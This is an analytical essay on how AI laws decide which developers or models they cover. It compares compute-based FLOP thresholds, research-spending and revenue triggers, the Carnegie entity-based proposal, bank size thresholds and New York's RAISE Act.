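Both the Commission and Erben and colleagues describe two ways to estimate a run. The hardware-based method multiplies chips, speed, time and utilisation, as before. The parameter-based method uses the size of the model and the amount of data:

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it trains on. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. For a mixture-of-experts model, the formula counts only the parameters active for each token. It ignores some of the computation for long texts, but for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B it gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, within about 6% of a detailed calculation.

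Take an invented model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

Its developer's logs show 8,000 H100s running for 46 days at 40% utilisation. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so the hardware-based estimate is

8,000 × 46 × 86,400 × 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.4 ≈ 1.26 × 10^25 FLOP.

One method puts the model below the EU's threshold and the other puts it above. A gap of this size is ordinary, as the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average in a comparison of 23 pairs of estimates. Erben and colleagues would therefore require both estimates and take their geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. For this model, the mean is about 1.06 × 10^25, just above the threshold.

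The Commission lets developers choose either method, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30%. A developer with both of these figures couldn't honestly report 9 × 10^24, because the total estimated from its own logs is 40% higher. A developer that had made only the parameter-based estimate could report 9 × 10^24 in good faith and would not be covered by the rules.

Erben and colleagues prefer the hardware-based method for regulation in general, because it is simple, works for any training technique and reveals little about a model's design. But it can't show how many operations each technique used. This is awkward for a rule like the EU's, which counts data generation but leaves out evaluations that may run on the same chips. A developer might have to run the two on separate hardware.

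An organisation-wide count needs less of that detail, because the company only has to separate research from everything else. The parameter-based method would be unworkable here, because it requires a model size and a token count for each of perhaps thousands of experiments. It could still help to check the few largest runs.

### One dataset, three models

Synthetic data is the hardest part of a per-model count because a developer can use it more than once. Suppose a company has a large model, Teacher, that took 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Running Teacher to write a private dataset takes another 6 × 10^24 FLOP. The company then trains three smaller models on the data: Ash on all of it, Birch on half and Cedar on a sixth. Their own training takes 7 × 10^24, 5 × 10^24 and 3 × 10^24 FLOP respectively. The table shows their totals in units of 10^24 FLOP, so the EU's threshold appears as 10.

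| What happens to the dataset's 6 units | Ash | Birch | Cedar | Above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model bears them | 7 | 5 | 3 | None |
| Each model bears a third | 9 | 7 | 5 | None |
| Each bears a share based on the data it used | 10.6 | 6.8 | 3.6 | Ash |
| The first model released, Ash, bears them all | 13 | 5 | 3 | Ash |
| Every model bears them all | 13 | 11 | 9 | Ash and Birch |

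The Commission gives no rule for sharing a dataset's compute between models. It does say to include all the compute that generated the data, even for discarded samples, which seems to support the method in the bottom row. Cedar's total would then include all the compute for a dataset it mostly didn't use. The three models' totals would add up to 33 units, although the company used only 21 on the dataset and the models.

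The other rows have problems too. If all of the dataset's compute counts towards the first model released, the company can release a tiny model first to absorb it. Dividing the compute by the amount of data each model used may still be unfair, because a small, carefully chosen part of the dataset might have improved Cedar more than the full set improved Ash. Erben and colleagues consider it exceptionally difficult to trace how compute used on one model leads to better data for another, and I know of no accounting rule that avoids this difficulty.

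Publishing the dataset would reduce its contribution to zero for all three models, because the Commission doesn't count publicly accessible synthetic data. But the company would also be giving the data to its competitors. Casper and colleagues suggest closing this loophole by still counting anything the same developer released openly within, say, six months before work on the new model began.

The rule's larger omission is the compute used to train Teacher. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* lists three sources of compute in distillation: training the student, training the teacher and running the teacher to produce its outputs. Policies typically count only the student's training. DistilBERT, an early student model, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. For private data, the EU's rule also counts running the teacher,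 but not training it. Adding Teacher's 50 units to each of the three small models' totals would put them all far above the threshold. The omission does less harm when one company makes both teacher and student, because Teacher is itself above the threshold and the company already has duties for it.

An organisation-wide count needs none of these rules. The dataset and the three small models add 21 units to the company's total, counted once, and Teacher adds 50 in the year the company trained it. If the company trained Teacher the year before, the latest total would include only the 21. A yearly count can therefore make a company look small when it relies on a compute-intensive model from an earlier year, unless the law takes several years into account.

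### Separating research from other work

The company still has to decide what counts as research. Teacher does the same kind of calculation when it generates training data as when it answers customers, possibly on the same chips. Suppose Teacher uses 10^26 FLOP in a year to serve customers, and the company saves 5% of the answers to train its next model. A regulator could count 5 × 10^24 FLOP as research because the answers became training data, or it could count none because the company would have produced the answers anyway.

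Classifying work by its purpose at the time is probably more practical, since a company can record the purpose when the job starts and doesn't have to revise last year's total when it finds a new use for old answers. The company could still mislabel jobs, but it makes only one decision per job, whereas a per-model count also requires it to divide each job's compute among models.

The division problem also recurs when data passes between companies. If an outside firm had written the dataset and sold it, the seller would record the 6 × 10^24 FLOP as service to a customer and the buyer wouldn't have run any chips, so neither company's research total would include the compute. Casper and colleagues would make the buyer count the compute behind its purchases, using an estimate if the seller won't disclose it. They also want separate thresholds for compute and cost, either of which would trigger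 the rules, partly because an auditor can check the price of such a purchase even when nobody outside the seller knows the FLOP count.

### Whether safety work should count

Casper and colleagues would let developers leave out the compute used for work that is done only to reduce risks to society and doesn't make the model more capable. Their examples include removing child sexual abuse material from training data, training models to refuse criminal requests and testing for national security risks. Without the exemption, a developer close to a threshold could stay under it by doing less of this work. Because developers may pass off other work as safety work, they would have to give an auditable justification for each exemption.

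Erben and colleagues advise against exempting safety training, because it is often hard to tell from training that improves capabilities and can itself improve them. One of their examples is Tülu 405B, a model from the research institute AllenAI. It went through preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. Developers use this method both to make models more helpful and to make them refuse harmful requests. The training raised Tülu's average test score from 58.2 to 61.2. It used about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, or one part in 80,000 of the compute used in the original training, so exempting such training would hardly change a per-model count.

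The Commission decides what compute to count without judging the developer's motives. Refusal training counts because it changes the model's weights, but evaluations and red-teaming don't because they only test the model.

That reasoning doesn't carry over well to an organisation-wide count. The Commission leaves out tests and exploratory research for much the same reason, that neither feeds directly into the model. But an organisation-wide count is meant to include exploratory research, and tests can serve the same purpose as that research. Developers who test whether a model can write malicious software also learn how well it writes software. Casper and colleagues' condition that exempt work have no side effects on capabilities would be hard to meet in a laboratory where teams share their results.

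The amounts are also larger, because a laboratory's safety research can include many experiments that never lead to a release. Suppose the threshold is 10^27 FLOP a year and a company uses 1.3 × 10^27. If the exemption were unlimited, the company could avoid the law by labelling about 23% of its research as safety work, and the regulator would have to check the experiments one by one to dispute the label. If the exemption were capped at 10% of the total, only companies using less than about 1.11 × 10^27 could avoid the law this way.

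Without an exemption, the harm to safety research would depend on how close a company is to the threshold. A company with 9.7 × 10^26 FLOP of other research would cross it by adding 5 × 10^25 FLOP of safety work, so it might decide not to do that work. It could cut other experiments instead, but safety work may be easier to give up if it brings in less money. A company at 3 × 10^27 FLOP has no such reason to cut safety work, because it has the same duties either way.

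A small capped exemption for tests on finished models is probably enough if the threshold only triggers duties. It would protect the work that a company just below the threshold is most likely to drop, and a regulator could check it fairly easily, since such tests leave the model's weights unchanged. A law that limited research compute, or charged for it by the FLOP, would need a broader exemption, because every safety experiment would take compute or money away from other research, even at the largest laboratories.

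## The Carnegie proposal to regulate developers by their yearly research spending

Per-model rules have to specify which compute belongs to which model, which is awkward under the EU's rule. Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed a way to avoid this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank. They argued that a law on frontier AI should apply to a company once its yearly spending on AI research passes a fixed sum, whatever the size of its models. Ball later joined the White House science office and, after leaving the government, drafted a federal bill with a similar test.

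The Carnegie proposal calls its approach entity-based regulation. It has a trigger, which determines whom the law covers, and duties, which covered companies must meet. Both would concern the company as a whole. The proposal includes sample wording for the trigger but doesn't endorse any particular duties. The possibilities it mentions range from publishing safety tests to inspections like those at nuclear power plants.

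### o1-mini and the limits of measuring a model

Ball had already criticised compute thresholds on economic grounds in *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*, a 2024 essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He argued that because compute is a cost, a developer that can get the same model from less compute will do so anyway, and a threshold gives it one more reason. His example was a Cohere model that beat the original GPT-4 with about an eighteenth of its parameters. US banking law also sorts companies by size, but banks generally want to grow.

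The Carnegie paper cites newer evidence from OpenAI's reasoning models. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1 and a much smaller version, o1-mini. The full model did far better than earlier frontier models in mathematics and coding, and o1-mini also beat many of them. A few months later o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in both subjects. Ball and Ramakrishnan think that o1-mini almost certainly took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, the compute threshold in California's vetoed SB 1047.

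They base this on a Microsoft research paper that put o1-mini at about 100 billion parameters, though they warn that the figure could be mistaken. If it is right, the parameter-based formula gives the amount of data that pre-training would have needed to reach the threshold:

10^26 ÷ (6 × 10^11) ≈ 1.7 × 10^14 tokens.

That is nearly eleven times as many tokens as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. If o1-mini had been pre-trained on as much data as Llama, that would have taken about 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP, just below even the EU's threshold. Reinforcement learning would have added to this, but probably not ten times as much.

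Models like o1 also perform better when they run for longer before answering, so their ability depends partly on compute used after training, which a count of training compute leaves out. In a lecture, the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown compared the effect to a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency.

An organisation-wide count also leaves out inference for customers, so it doesn't measure this source of ability any better. It would still have covered o1-mini, because OpenAI spent about five times the proposed $1 billion threshold on research compute in 2024, a year in which no model is known to have reached 10^26 FLOP.

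The paper also lists questions that a legal definition of training compute has to settle. The European Commission has since answered some of them in its guidelines, such as how to treat synthetic data and failed runs. Others are harder. If models come to learn continuously while they serve customers, all their inference might count as training, and any popular model would eventually cross any threshold. A covered model might also produce a more efficient design, which its developer then uses to train a new model below the threshold. A legislator could decide that the new model is covered too, but would then have to say what happens if people did half the design work, or if the new model designs a third. American states might also answer these questions differently, so that a model is covered in one state but not in the next.

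Developers fine-tune, combine and update their models all the time, so if a law requires a safety report for each new model, somebody has to decide whether an update has created one. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead require a covered company to report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities it had found in any of its systems. It would also report major decisions made between those dates if they were likely to increase a system's abilities substantially or add a serious risk. The company would not have to decide where one model ends and the next begins, but it would still have to judge what counts as a substantial increase.

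### Risks that belong to the company

Some dangers come from how a company works. A developer could guard a valuable training method so badly that a foreign government steals it and builds a powerful model. An employee could sabotage the systems that keep the company's models safe, or managers could quietly abolish the internal body meant to prevent such things. A company could also use its best model to trade on financial markets without releasing it.

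Models that are fairly safe alone can be dangerous together. In one of the paper's examples, a company owns a highly capable autonomous agent without hazardous biological knowledge and a much weaker model that has it. In another, a developer runs hundreds of small models in parallel on parts of one task. Each model may be far below a compute threshold, but the whole system could still be as dangerous as one large model.

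Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer banking to medicine as a precedent. US regulators deal with drugs one product at a time. Drug development is slow and changes little from year to year, and a drugmaker's later actions seldom make a pill it has already sold more dangerous. Financial products change quickly, and a failure inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight, so many rules apply to the whole bank and depend on its size. An AI model that runs on its developer's own servers is much like a bank's product, because the developer can change the model or its safeguards at any time. A model that anyone can download is closer to a pill, because its developer can't recall or repair the copies.

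This supports duties that cover the whole company, but it is a weaker argument for a spending trigger, because a law could impose the same duties on any developer that had trained a single model above 10^26 FLOP. The paper accepts this mixed design as a possible intermediate step, though it would bring back the problems of measuring training compute. The case for a spending trigger therefore depends on those problems, and on whether a spending threshold identifies the right companies and continues to do so.

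### $1 billion in a year and $1 billion in three years

The paper's sample wording defines a "covered frontier developer" as one that spent more than $1 billion on covered research in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one. Covered research means work intended to develop or train advanced models on large and varied data, "with the express or foreseeable aim" of producing broad abilities. The models must be meant to handle many kinds of intellectual task and to adapt or reason at roughly the level of a typical person or better.

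Under this definition, the purpose of the research matters more than the dollar figure in distinguishing the invented companies Solo and Patchwork. At 25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, each company's 10^27 FLOP would cost about $2.2 billion, well above the threshold. But Patchwork's fraud filter and demand forecast aren't intended to have broad abilities, so its covered spending would be zero. The word "foreseeable" makes it harder for Solo to avoid regulation by denying that it is pursuing such abilities.

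Covered spending includes salaries and data as well as chips. The paper also mentions a variant that counts only compute, which is closer to an organisation-wide compute count. Keeping the $1 billion figure for this variant would raise the threshold considerably. OpenAI's estimated $5 billion of research compute in 2024 was about 64% of the research and development expenses in its accounts. At that ratio, a company with $1 billion of research spending would spend only $640 million on compute, so the variant would not cover it. A regulator could check compute against cloud companies' invoices, but would miss a laboratory with few chips and very highly paid researchers. The paper suggests that a law could also combine the two tests, covering companies that meet either one or only those that meet both.

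Ball (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025*, kept the $1 billion threshold and nearly the same definition of frontier research, but changed the period from one year to the preceding 36 months, on a rolling basis. His draft bill counts a developer's spending together with that of its affiliates. Ball's newsletter post presenting the bill, Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, uses the phrase "annual spending", but the bill's threshold averages about $333 million a year. The following examples show how the change of period affects three invented companies that start spending in January 2027 and spend evenly through the year.

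| Frontier research spending | Carnegie sample wording | Ball's draft bill |
|---|---|---|
| $400 million every year | Never covered | Covered after 30 months |
| $1.5 billion a year | Covered from January 2027, because of its plans | Reaches the threshold after 8 months |
| $1.2 billion in 2027, then $50 million a year | Covered in 2027 and 2028 | Covered from late 2027 to spring 2030 |

The bill thus covers smaller developers and covers them for longer, but it takes longer to cover a new one. The delay is longer than the table shows, because a newly covered developer does not have to publish its safety framework until 120 days after its audited accounts first show that it crossed the threshold. If auditors sign the second company's 2027 accounts in March 2028, the framework is due that July, 18 months after the company began. Several generations of models can appear in that time. The Carnegie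 wording avoids the delay by relying on the company's own plans, which are harder to check than accounts and can change mid-year.

The bill counts spending under standard US accounting rules if it is "predominantly attributable" to frontier research. Read literally, this means a company would count all of a cloud contract if it used 55% of it for research, but none if it used 45%. The definition lists data, staff and contracted services, but not compute. Rented chips probably count as a contracted service. The treatment of purchased chips is less clear, because accountants normally spread their cost over several years. A developer that owns its hardware might therefore cross the threshold later than a rival that rents the same amount.

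Ball uses two companies to explain why he chose spending as the test. Safe Superintelligence spends heavily on research but intends to release nothing until it reaches "superintelligence", so a test based on products or customers would miss it. Character.AI, a chatbot service, had many users but probably didn't spend enough on research to be covered. The bill has a separate trigger for companies like Character.AI. A developer would have to publish a description of how its models should behave if it had 25 million monthly users and minors might use its products.

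### Anthropic's spending and revenue cut-offs

Anthropic published its own suggestion, *The need for transparency in Frontier AI*, on July 7, 2025, the same day as the Carnegie paper. It gives examples of cut-offs that the company had discussed internally: yearly revenue of around $100 million, or yearly research or capital spending of around $1 billion. Anthropic wanted to combine such figures with compute, cost and test results, and to have them reviewed periodically.

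A law with these cut-offs that looked only at the previous year would probably not have covered Anthropic when it released Claude 3, one of the leading models of its generation, in March 2024. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* puts the company's revenue that January at a yearly rate of $87 million. Its compute and infrastructure had cost $433 million in 2023, so its research spending that year was probably below $1 billion too. The Carnegie wording might have covered it, because Anthropic's compute spending was growing about fourfold a year and its planned spending for 2024 may well have exceeded $1 billion. Any gap in coverage would have been short, since revenue reached a yearly rate of $1 billion in December 2024.

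A year later, Anthropic changed its position. Its Advanced AI Framework, published in June (Anthropic, 2026), would cover a developer only if it makes models that take more than 10^25 FLOP to make and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research. The test no longer counts capital spending, which seems sensible because a company can spend billions on data centres and rent them all to others.

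In this version, research spending can bring a company with a large model but little revenue, such as a laboratory without a product, under the rules. A company whose models all stay below the compute threshold isn't covered, however much it spends on research. Anthropic expects that dangerous models may come to need less compute, and suggests adding a threshold based on capabilities.

Federal legislators have so far preferred to classify developers by revenue rather than research spending. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act that keeps the threshold of 10^26 FLOP per model, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that the draft defines large frontier developers as those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. A company with nothing to sell, like Safe Superintelligence, would presumably not meet that definition.

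### How quickly each threshold goes out of date

Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a company threshold to need updating much less often than a model threshold, because frontier companies and their budgets change more slowly than models. They also think legislators without technical training can follow budgets more easily.

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many AI models will exceed fixed FLOP thresholds. They assumed that the world's AI compute would grow about 4.1-fold a year, and that 40% of it would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026 and 30% after that. They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions that held from 2017 to 2023, and ran the simulation 1,000 times. The table gives the median number of models ever released above each threshold.

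| Training compute | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2028 | 90% range for 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 10^25 FLOP | 45 | 77 | 165 | 103–306 |
| More than 10^26 FLOP | 7 | 24 | 81 | 45–148 |
| More than 10^27 FLOP | 0 | 2 | 27 | 9–56 |

Epoch AI also concluded from its own projections that regulators must either cope with a large number of models or keep raising the threshold. The forecast for 10^26 may be too high, because it assumes that developers will keep putting the usual share of their compute into very large runs, and most of Anthropic's 2026 models used less compute.

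Counting models also overstates how many more companies a law would cover. If a developer already has ten models above the threshold, an eleventh gives the regulator more to review but doesn't increase the number of companies covered. Eighty-one models could belong to fifteen developers. It would be fairer to compare how fast each kind of threshold falls behind the frontier.

In 2024, $1 billion was a fifth of what OpenAI spent on research compute. If research takes half of OpenAI's projected compute bill for 2026, $1 billion is now a twenty-fifth, which implies that the research compute budget has grown about 2.2-fold a year. Kumar and Manning cite growth of four to five times a year in the training compute of frontier models. At these rates, a fixed threshold falls to a tenth of its original level relative to the frontier in about three years if it is set in dollars, and in about a year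 and a half if it is set in FLOP.

A spending threshold would need revising less often than a FLOP threshold, but "much less often" overstates the difference. It might need revising every two or three years, which is still frequent for a legislature. Leaving it unrevised would probably do less harm to safety, because it would cover more and more companies but still cover the leaders, which an outdated FLOP threshold may not.

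Ball's 2024 argument also applies to his own trigger, because research spending, like compute, is a cost that a company would gladly halve if it could get the same results. Bank assets are different, since a bank earns money from them. Spending has worked as a marker of frontier developers because laboratories have used their savings to do more research. If a laboratory someday automated its research and cut its budget, a spending trigger could stop covering it.

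Adjusting the threshold for inflation, as Anthropic recommends for its revenue figure, would make little difference. At 3% inflation, a $1 billion threshold would rise by $30 million in a year, while a leading developer's budget may grow by several billion. A relative threshold would do better. When Kumar and Manning counted only models within a factor of ten of the largest yet trained, their median forecast stayed at 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028.

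A law on companies could likewise cover every developer that spends at least a tenth as much as the biggest spender. Based on the estimate for OpenAI, the threshold would now be about $2.5 billion a year in research compute. It would adjust without new legislation, but a company could fall below it without becoming any safer, because a rival had spent more. Whether this is acceptable depends on whether the danger comes from being ahead of everyone else or from reaching a certain level of ability.

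### Splitting the spending among several companies

The obvious way for a developer to avoid a spending threshold is to split its research among subsidiaries. A developer with a research budget of $1.6 billion could set up four subsidiaries that spend $400 million each, all below the $1 billion threshold.

Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that American law already has ways to deal with this trick. Courts can "pierce the veil" of a company and hold its owners responsible when the separation is a sham. Bankruptcy courts can pool the assets and debts of related companies, labour law can treat nominally separate businesses as one employer, and banking law has tests for whether one company controls another. They add that few companies can credibly claim to be at the frontier, so a split made in bad faith would be obvious.

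The last point is persuasive for a company like OpenAI, which could hardly break up its research without anyone noticing. Courts generally pierce corporate veils and pool assets case by case, during disputes, but under a threshold companies need to know in advance which spending to add up. Banking's control tests are the most useful precedent for this, and Ball wrote such a test into his bill. Under his test, one company controls another if it holds at least 25% of the votes, can appoint most of the board, or otherwise has a controlling influence. Companies under common control add their spending together, so the four subsidiaries count as one developer with $1.6 billion.

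A fixed percentage can also misclassify companies. Suppose that one investor holds 25% of the votes in two unrelated start-ups, each of which has spent $600 million on frontier research in three years. Under the bill's definition, the investor controls both, so they are affiliates. Their combined $1.2 billion would bring both under the law even if they share no staff, chips or results. Yet two companies that share all their research, but only by contract, might not count as affiliates. The phrase "controlling influence" could cover some of these cases, but it is less certain than a percentage. A law could probably avoid most such mistakes by combining the budgets only of companies that also share researchers, chips or model weights.

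### How banks behave near size thresholds

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 imposed heavier duties on US banks whose assets exceeded certain thresholds. Above $10 billion, banks faced a new consumer regulator, yearly stress tests and a cap on the fees they charge shops for debit-card payments. *Fear of $10 Billion* (2016), a post on the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics, compared roughly five years before the Act with roughly five years after it. Among quarterly records of banks with $9 billion to $11 billion in assets, the share below $10 billion rose from 48% to 77%. Banks just under $10 billion also became less likely to cross that threshold and stay above it for a year, with the share of records followed by such a crossing falling from 15% to 7%. Banks with $7 billion to $9 billion or $11 billion to $13 billion in assets showed no such shift.

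Hou and Warusawitharana (2018), in *Effects of fixed nominal thresholds for enhanced supervision*, found the same pattern with a different measure, the ratio of the number of banks up to 20% below a threshold to the number up to 20% above it. At $10 billion, this ratio rose from 1.2 before the crisis to 3.3 in 2015–2017. At $25 billion, where no important rule began, it stayed at 1.4. Banks seem to have changed their business as well as their accounting, since Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018), in *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds*, found that banks just below the thresholds increased their assets and loans more slowly. However, Hou and Warusawitharana also mention a study in which banks subject to the fee cap raised other charges and showed no sign of avoiding the threshold.

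From 2020, regulators replaced the $50 billion threshold with a series of steps starting at $100 billion. According to the Cleveland Fed's *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* (2026), banks then clustered less below $50 billion and began to cluster below $100 billion and, more weakly, below $250 billion. Banks kept growing, and five crossed the $100 billion threshold in the years after the change, compared with four before. The costs that led banks to cluster look small. The article cites an estimate of about $4 million a year for a bank just above the old $50 billion threshold, only $1 million of which came from the rules that began there.

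Some AI developers would probably stay below the threshold too, as some banks do, but the leaders wouldn't. A bank whose assets grow by 5% a year takes more than eight years to get from $8 billion to $12 billion, so it has plenty of time to plan around the threshold. A laboratory whose research budget grows 2.2-fold a year goes from $800 million to $1.2 billion in about six months. It would have to give up its place at the frontier to avoid publishing a safety framework. A developer with a flat budget of $950 million would lose much less by staying there. Heavier duties would give developers more reason to stay below the threshold. The debit-fee cap alone cost the larger banks an estimated $10 billion a year in income, whereas most frontier developers already write the kind of document that Ball's bill requires.

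Banking regulation also offers ways to make the jump in requirements at a threshold less abrupt. The Congressional Research Service's *Over the Line* describes simple asset thresholds as objective and transparent, but warns of "cliff" effects when a rule depends on one yes-or-no test. Hou and Warusawitharana suggest increasing requirements gradually with size. An AI law could, for example, require a published safety framework at $500 million of research spending and outside audits only at $5 billion.

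The comparison with banks is weakest on accounting. A bank's total assets appear as one figure in its regulatory filings, averaged over four quarters, and include whatever the bank owns. A developer largely decides for itself what counts as frontier research. If it had a research budget of $1.1 billion, it could get below the $1 billion threshold by describing $150 million of the work as product development, without creating a subsidiary. Bank regulators sometimes guard against this kind of avoidance by using two measures. Their rule on trading risk applies to a bank whose trading positions reach either $1 billion or 10% of its assets. An AI law could similarly cover a developer whose spending passes either $1 billion on frontier research or some larger sum on all its compute, including compute used to serve customers. Relabelling research wouldn't change the second figure, but the law would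 then need a purpose test to exclude companies that use a lot of compute for ordinary business.

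## New York's RAISE Act and the move from total compute cost to revenue

In June 2025 New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. It applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. This total was much narrower than the organisation-wide count it resembles, and it rarely determined which companies the bill covered. In March 2026 New York replaced the spending test with one based on revenue.

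### What went into the $100 million

The first version of the bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), appeared in March 2025 and defined "compute cost" as the cost of the compute used to train a model. It didn't say where training began or ended, so a developer might have had to include the failed runs and tests that led up to the model. Each year, the developer would also have had to hire an auditor and report the updated total compute cost of its frontier models to the state's attorney general. The maximum fine would have been 5% of that total for a first violation and 15% for later ones.

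The text that passed in June, a later print of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), limited compute cost to the "final training run". It dropped the yearly report, so developers no longer had to report their total compute costs, though they still had to calculate them. It also set the maximum fines at $10 million and $30 million, the amounts the old percentages would have produced for a total compute cost of $200 million.

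The bill's method of pricing compute is worth copying. It used the average published price of American cloud compute when training began, regardless of what the developer paid. Under this method, a company with a cheap long-term contract would have the same compute cost as a competitor that paid full price for the same chips. This would remove much of the distortion that makes actual spending a poor guide to capacity at OpenAI and Anthropic.

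The total included only frontier models, so experiments didn't count. A model qualified if it was trained with more than 10^26 operations and its compute cost more than $100 million. A smaller model distilled from one of these also qualified if its own compute cost more than $5 million. OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on research compute in 2024. Of that, the total would probably have included the final training run of GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI estimates cost about $390 million, and perhaps a few distilled models.

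The total would have been zero for the invented companies Solo and Patchwork. Solo's final run of 8 × 10^25 FLOP would cost about $180 million at 25% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, but it is below the 10^26 FLOP threshold for a frontier model, and Patchwork's projects are far below it. Adding up models would seem most useful for a developer with five strong models of 8 × 10^25 FLOP each, but its total would also have been zero, because none of the five was a frontier model on its own.

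### When the total made a difference

The June bill covered a "large developer", meaning one that had trained at least one frontier model and had spent over $100 million in total on training frontier models. An ordinary frontier model cost more than $100 million by definition, so any developer that had trained one met both conditions. A distilled frontier model cost more than $5 million, so a developer that had trained 20 of them also met both. The spending total therefore affected coverage only for developers with between one and 19 distilled frontier models and no ordinary ones.

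| What the developer has trained | Total under the June bill | Covered? | Did the total decide it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary frontier model at $101 million | $101 million | Yes | No |
| One distilled model at $30 million | $30 million | No | Yes |
| Four distilled models at $30 million each | $120 million | Yes | Yes |
| Twenty distilled models at $5.1 million each | $102 million | Yes | No |
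| A hundred distilled models at $4 million each | $0 | No | No |

The threshold for total compute cost only narrowed the bill's coverage. Without it, the bill would have covered everyone who had trained a frontier model, including the company with one distilled model at $30 million. The threshold exempted companies that had distilled a few models fairly cheaply, perhaps from a competitor's large model, since the definition didn't require the developer to own that model.

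The March version came closer to adding up small projects. It set no minimum cost for each distilled model, as long as the developer had at least one frontier model that cost more than $5 million. The March wording would have covered a company with one distilled model at $6 million and a hundred at $1 million each, because its total was $106 million. The June wording would not have covered it, because only the $6 million model counted. Even in March, though, every model in the total had to descend from an ordinary frontier model, so Patchwork's fraud filter would not have counted.

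Neither version put a time limit on the total. A developer that had once passed $100 million would have stayed above it for good, even if it had stopped training large models, so the law's reach could only grow. A yearly count starts again each January, which can make a company look small if it did its expensive training the year before. A lifetime total avoids that problem.

### Why New York switched to revenue

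Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would later pass agreed changes, known in New York as chapter amendments. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) makes these changes by replacing the original article with a new one. A frontier model is now defined as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, with no minimum cost. A "large frontier developer" is a company that has trained or begun to train such a model and, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

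The documented reason for the change is consistency with California. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, a law firm's briefing, notes that the revenue figure is the same as SB 53's, which could make it easier for large developers to comply in several states. While the June bill was awaiting signature, Gluck had pointed out in *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act* that thresholds of $100 million in compute and $500 million in revenue could cover different companies. With a shared test, a company doesn't have to make two calculations that might give different results. Consistency is a good reason to use California's measure, but it would apply equally to any measure California had chosen.

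The amendment narrowed the law in some respects and widened it in others. Morrison Foerster describes it as narrowing the group of large developers, and it exempts companies that spend heavily but sell little and drops distilled models. A run of 10^26 FLOP on H100s at 40% utilisation and $1.40 per chip-hour costs about $98 million, so a model just above that size could have cost too little to fall under the June bill, and falling chip prices would have excluded more such models each year. The amended law covers these models. Their developers, whatever their revenue, must publish a short report when they release a model and report serious safety incidents within 72 hours.

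The fullest argument for using revenue is *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds* (Appenzeller and Perault, 2025), published about two weeks before the June vote. It criticises thresholds based on compute and training cost, including proposals set at $100 million, the RAISE bill's figure. The publisher, Andreessen Horowitz, is a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups and benefits when laws exempt them.

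Their main point is that an AI start-up can have an enormous training bill before it has any customers, so it looks like a large company by training cost when its revenue is still small. They also argue that training costs are hard to assign. If one developer spends $40 million on pre-training and another spends $10 million fine-tuning the result, it isn't obvious whether the second developer's model cost $10 million or $50 million. They estimate that as much as 90% of the true cost of a model comes before its final run, which is close to Epoch AI's figure for OpenAI. They fear that a $100 million threshold that included this research would catch many small developers.

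These objections apply more strongly to the March 2025 version of the RAISE Act, which could have included research costs, than to the June version, which counted only final runs. The June bill would have applied to a start-up only if it had spent over $100 million on the final run of a single model, or on distilled models combined. A company with that much money can afford to write a safety document, even if all the money came from investors. Assigning costs is difficult, as the EU's rules for synthetic data show, but the June bill largely avoided the problem by leaving most costs out.

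Appenzeller and Perault concede that a low revenue threshold would also catch start-ups, and give a Colorado proposal set at $5 million as an example. They say a $100 billion threshold proposed in Texas would still separate small companies from large ones. That threshold would have exempted OpenAI in 2025, when the company spent $34 billion and lost money. Appenzeller and Perault want to identify companies that can afford the cost of regulation. But a law about catastrophic risk also has to cover companies whose models could cause a catastrophe, and revenue doesn't help much in identifying them.

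### A laboratory without sales

A hypothetical laboratory, Cloister, has raised $3 billion from investors and sells nothing. It trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP for about $450 million and uses it internally to design medicines that are years from the market.

The June 2025 bill would have covered Cloister in full. Its definition of "deploy" included a developer's own use of a frontier model for anything other than training and testing, so Cloister would have had to publish a safety protocol before using its model that way. Under the amended law, deploying means making a model available to someone else, so Cloister, which releases nothing, needn't publish a release report. Because it has no revenue, it also needn't publish a safety framework or send the state a summary, normally every three months, of its assessments of the risks from internal use.

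Cloister would still have to report serious incidents and avoid making misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the clause that lets the attorney general seek fines mentions only large frontier developers. New York's amended law therefore requires little of the kind of company that outsiders know least about. The real company most like Cloister is Safe Superintelligence, Ball's example of a laboratory without products. Outsiders don't know whether it has trained a model above 10^26 FLOP.

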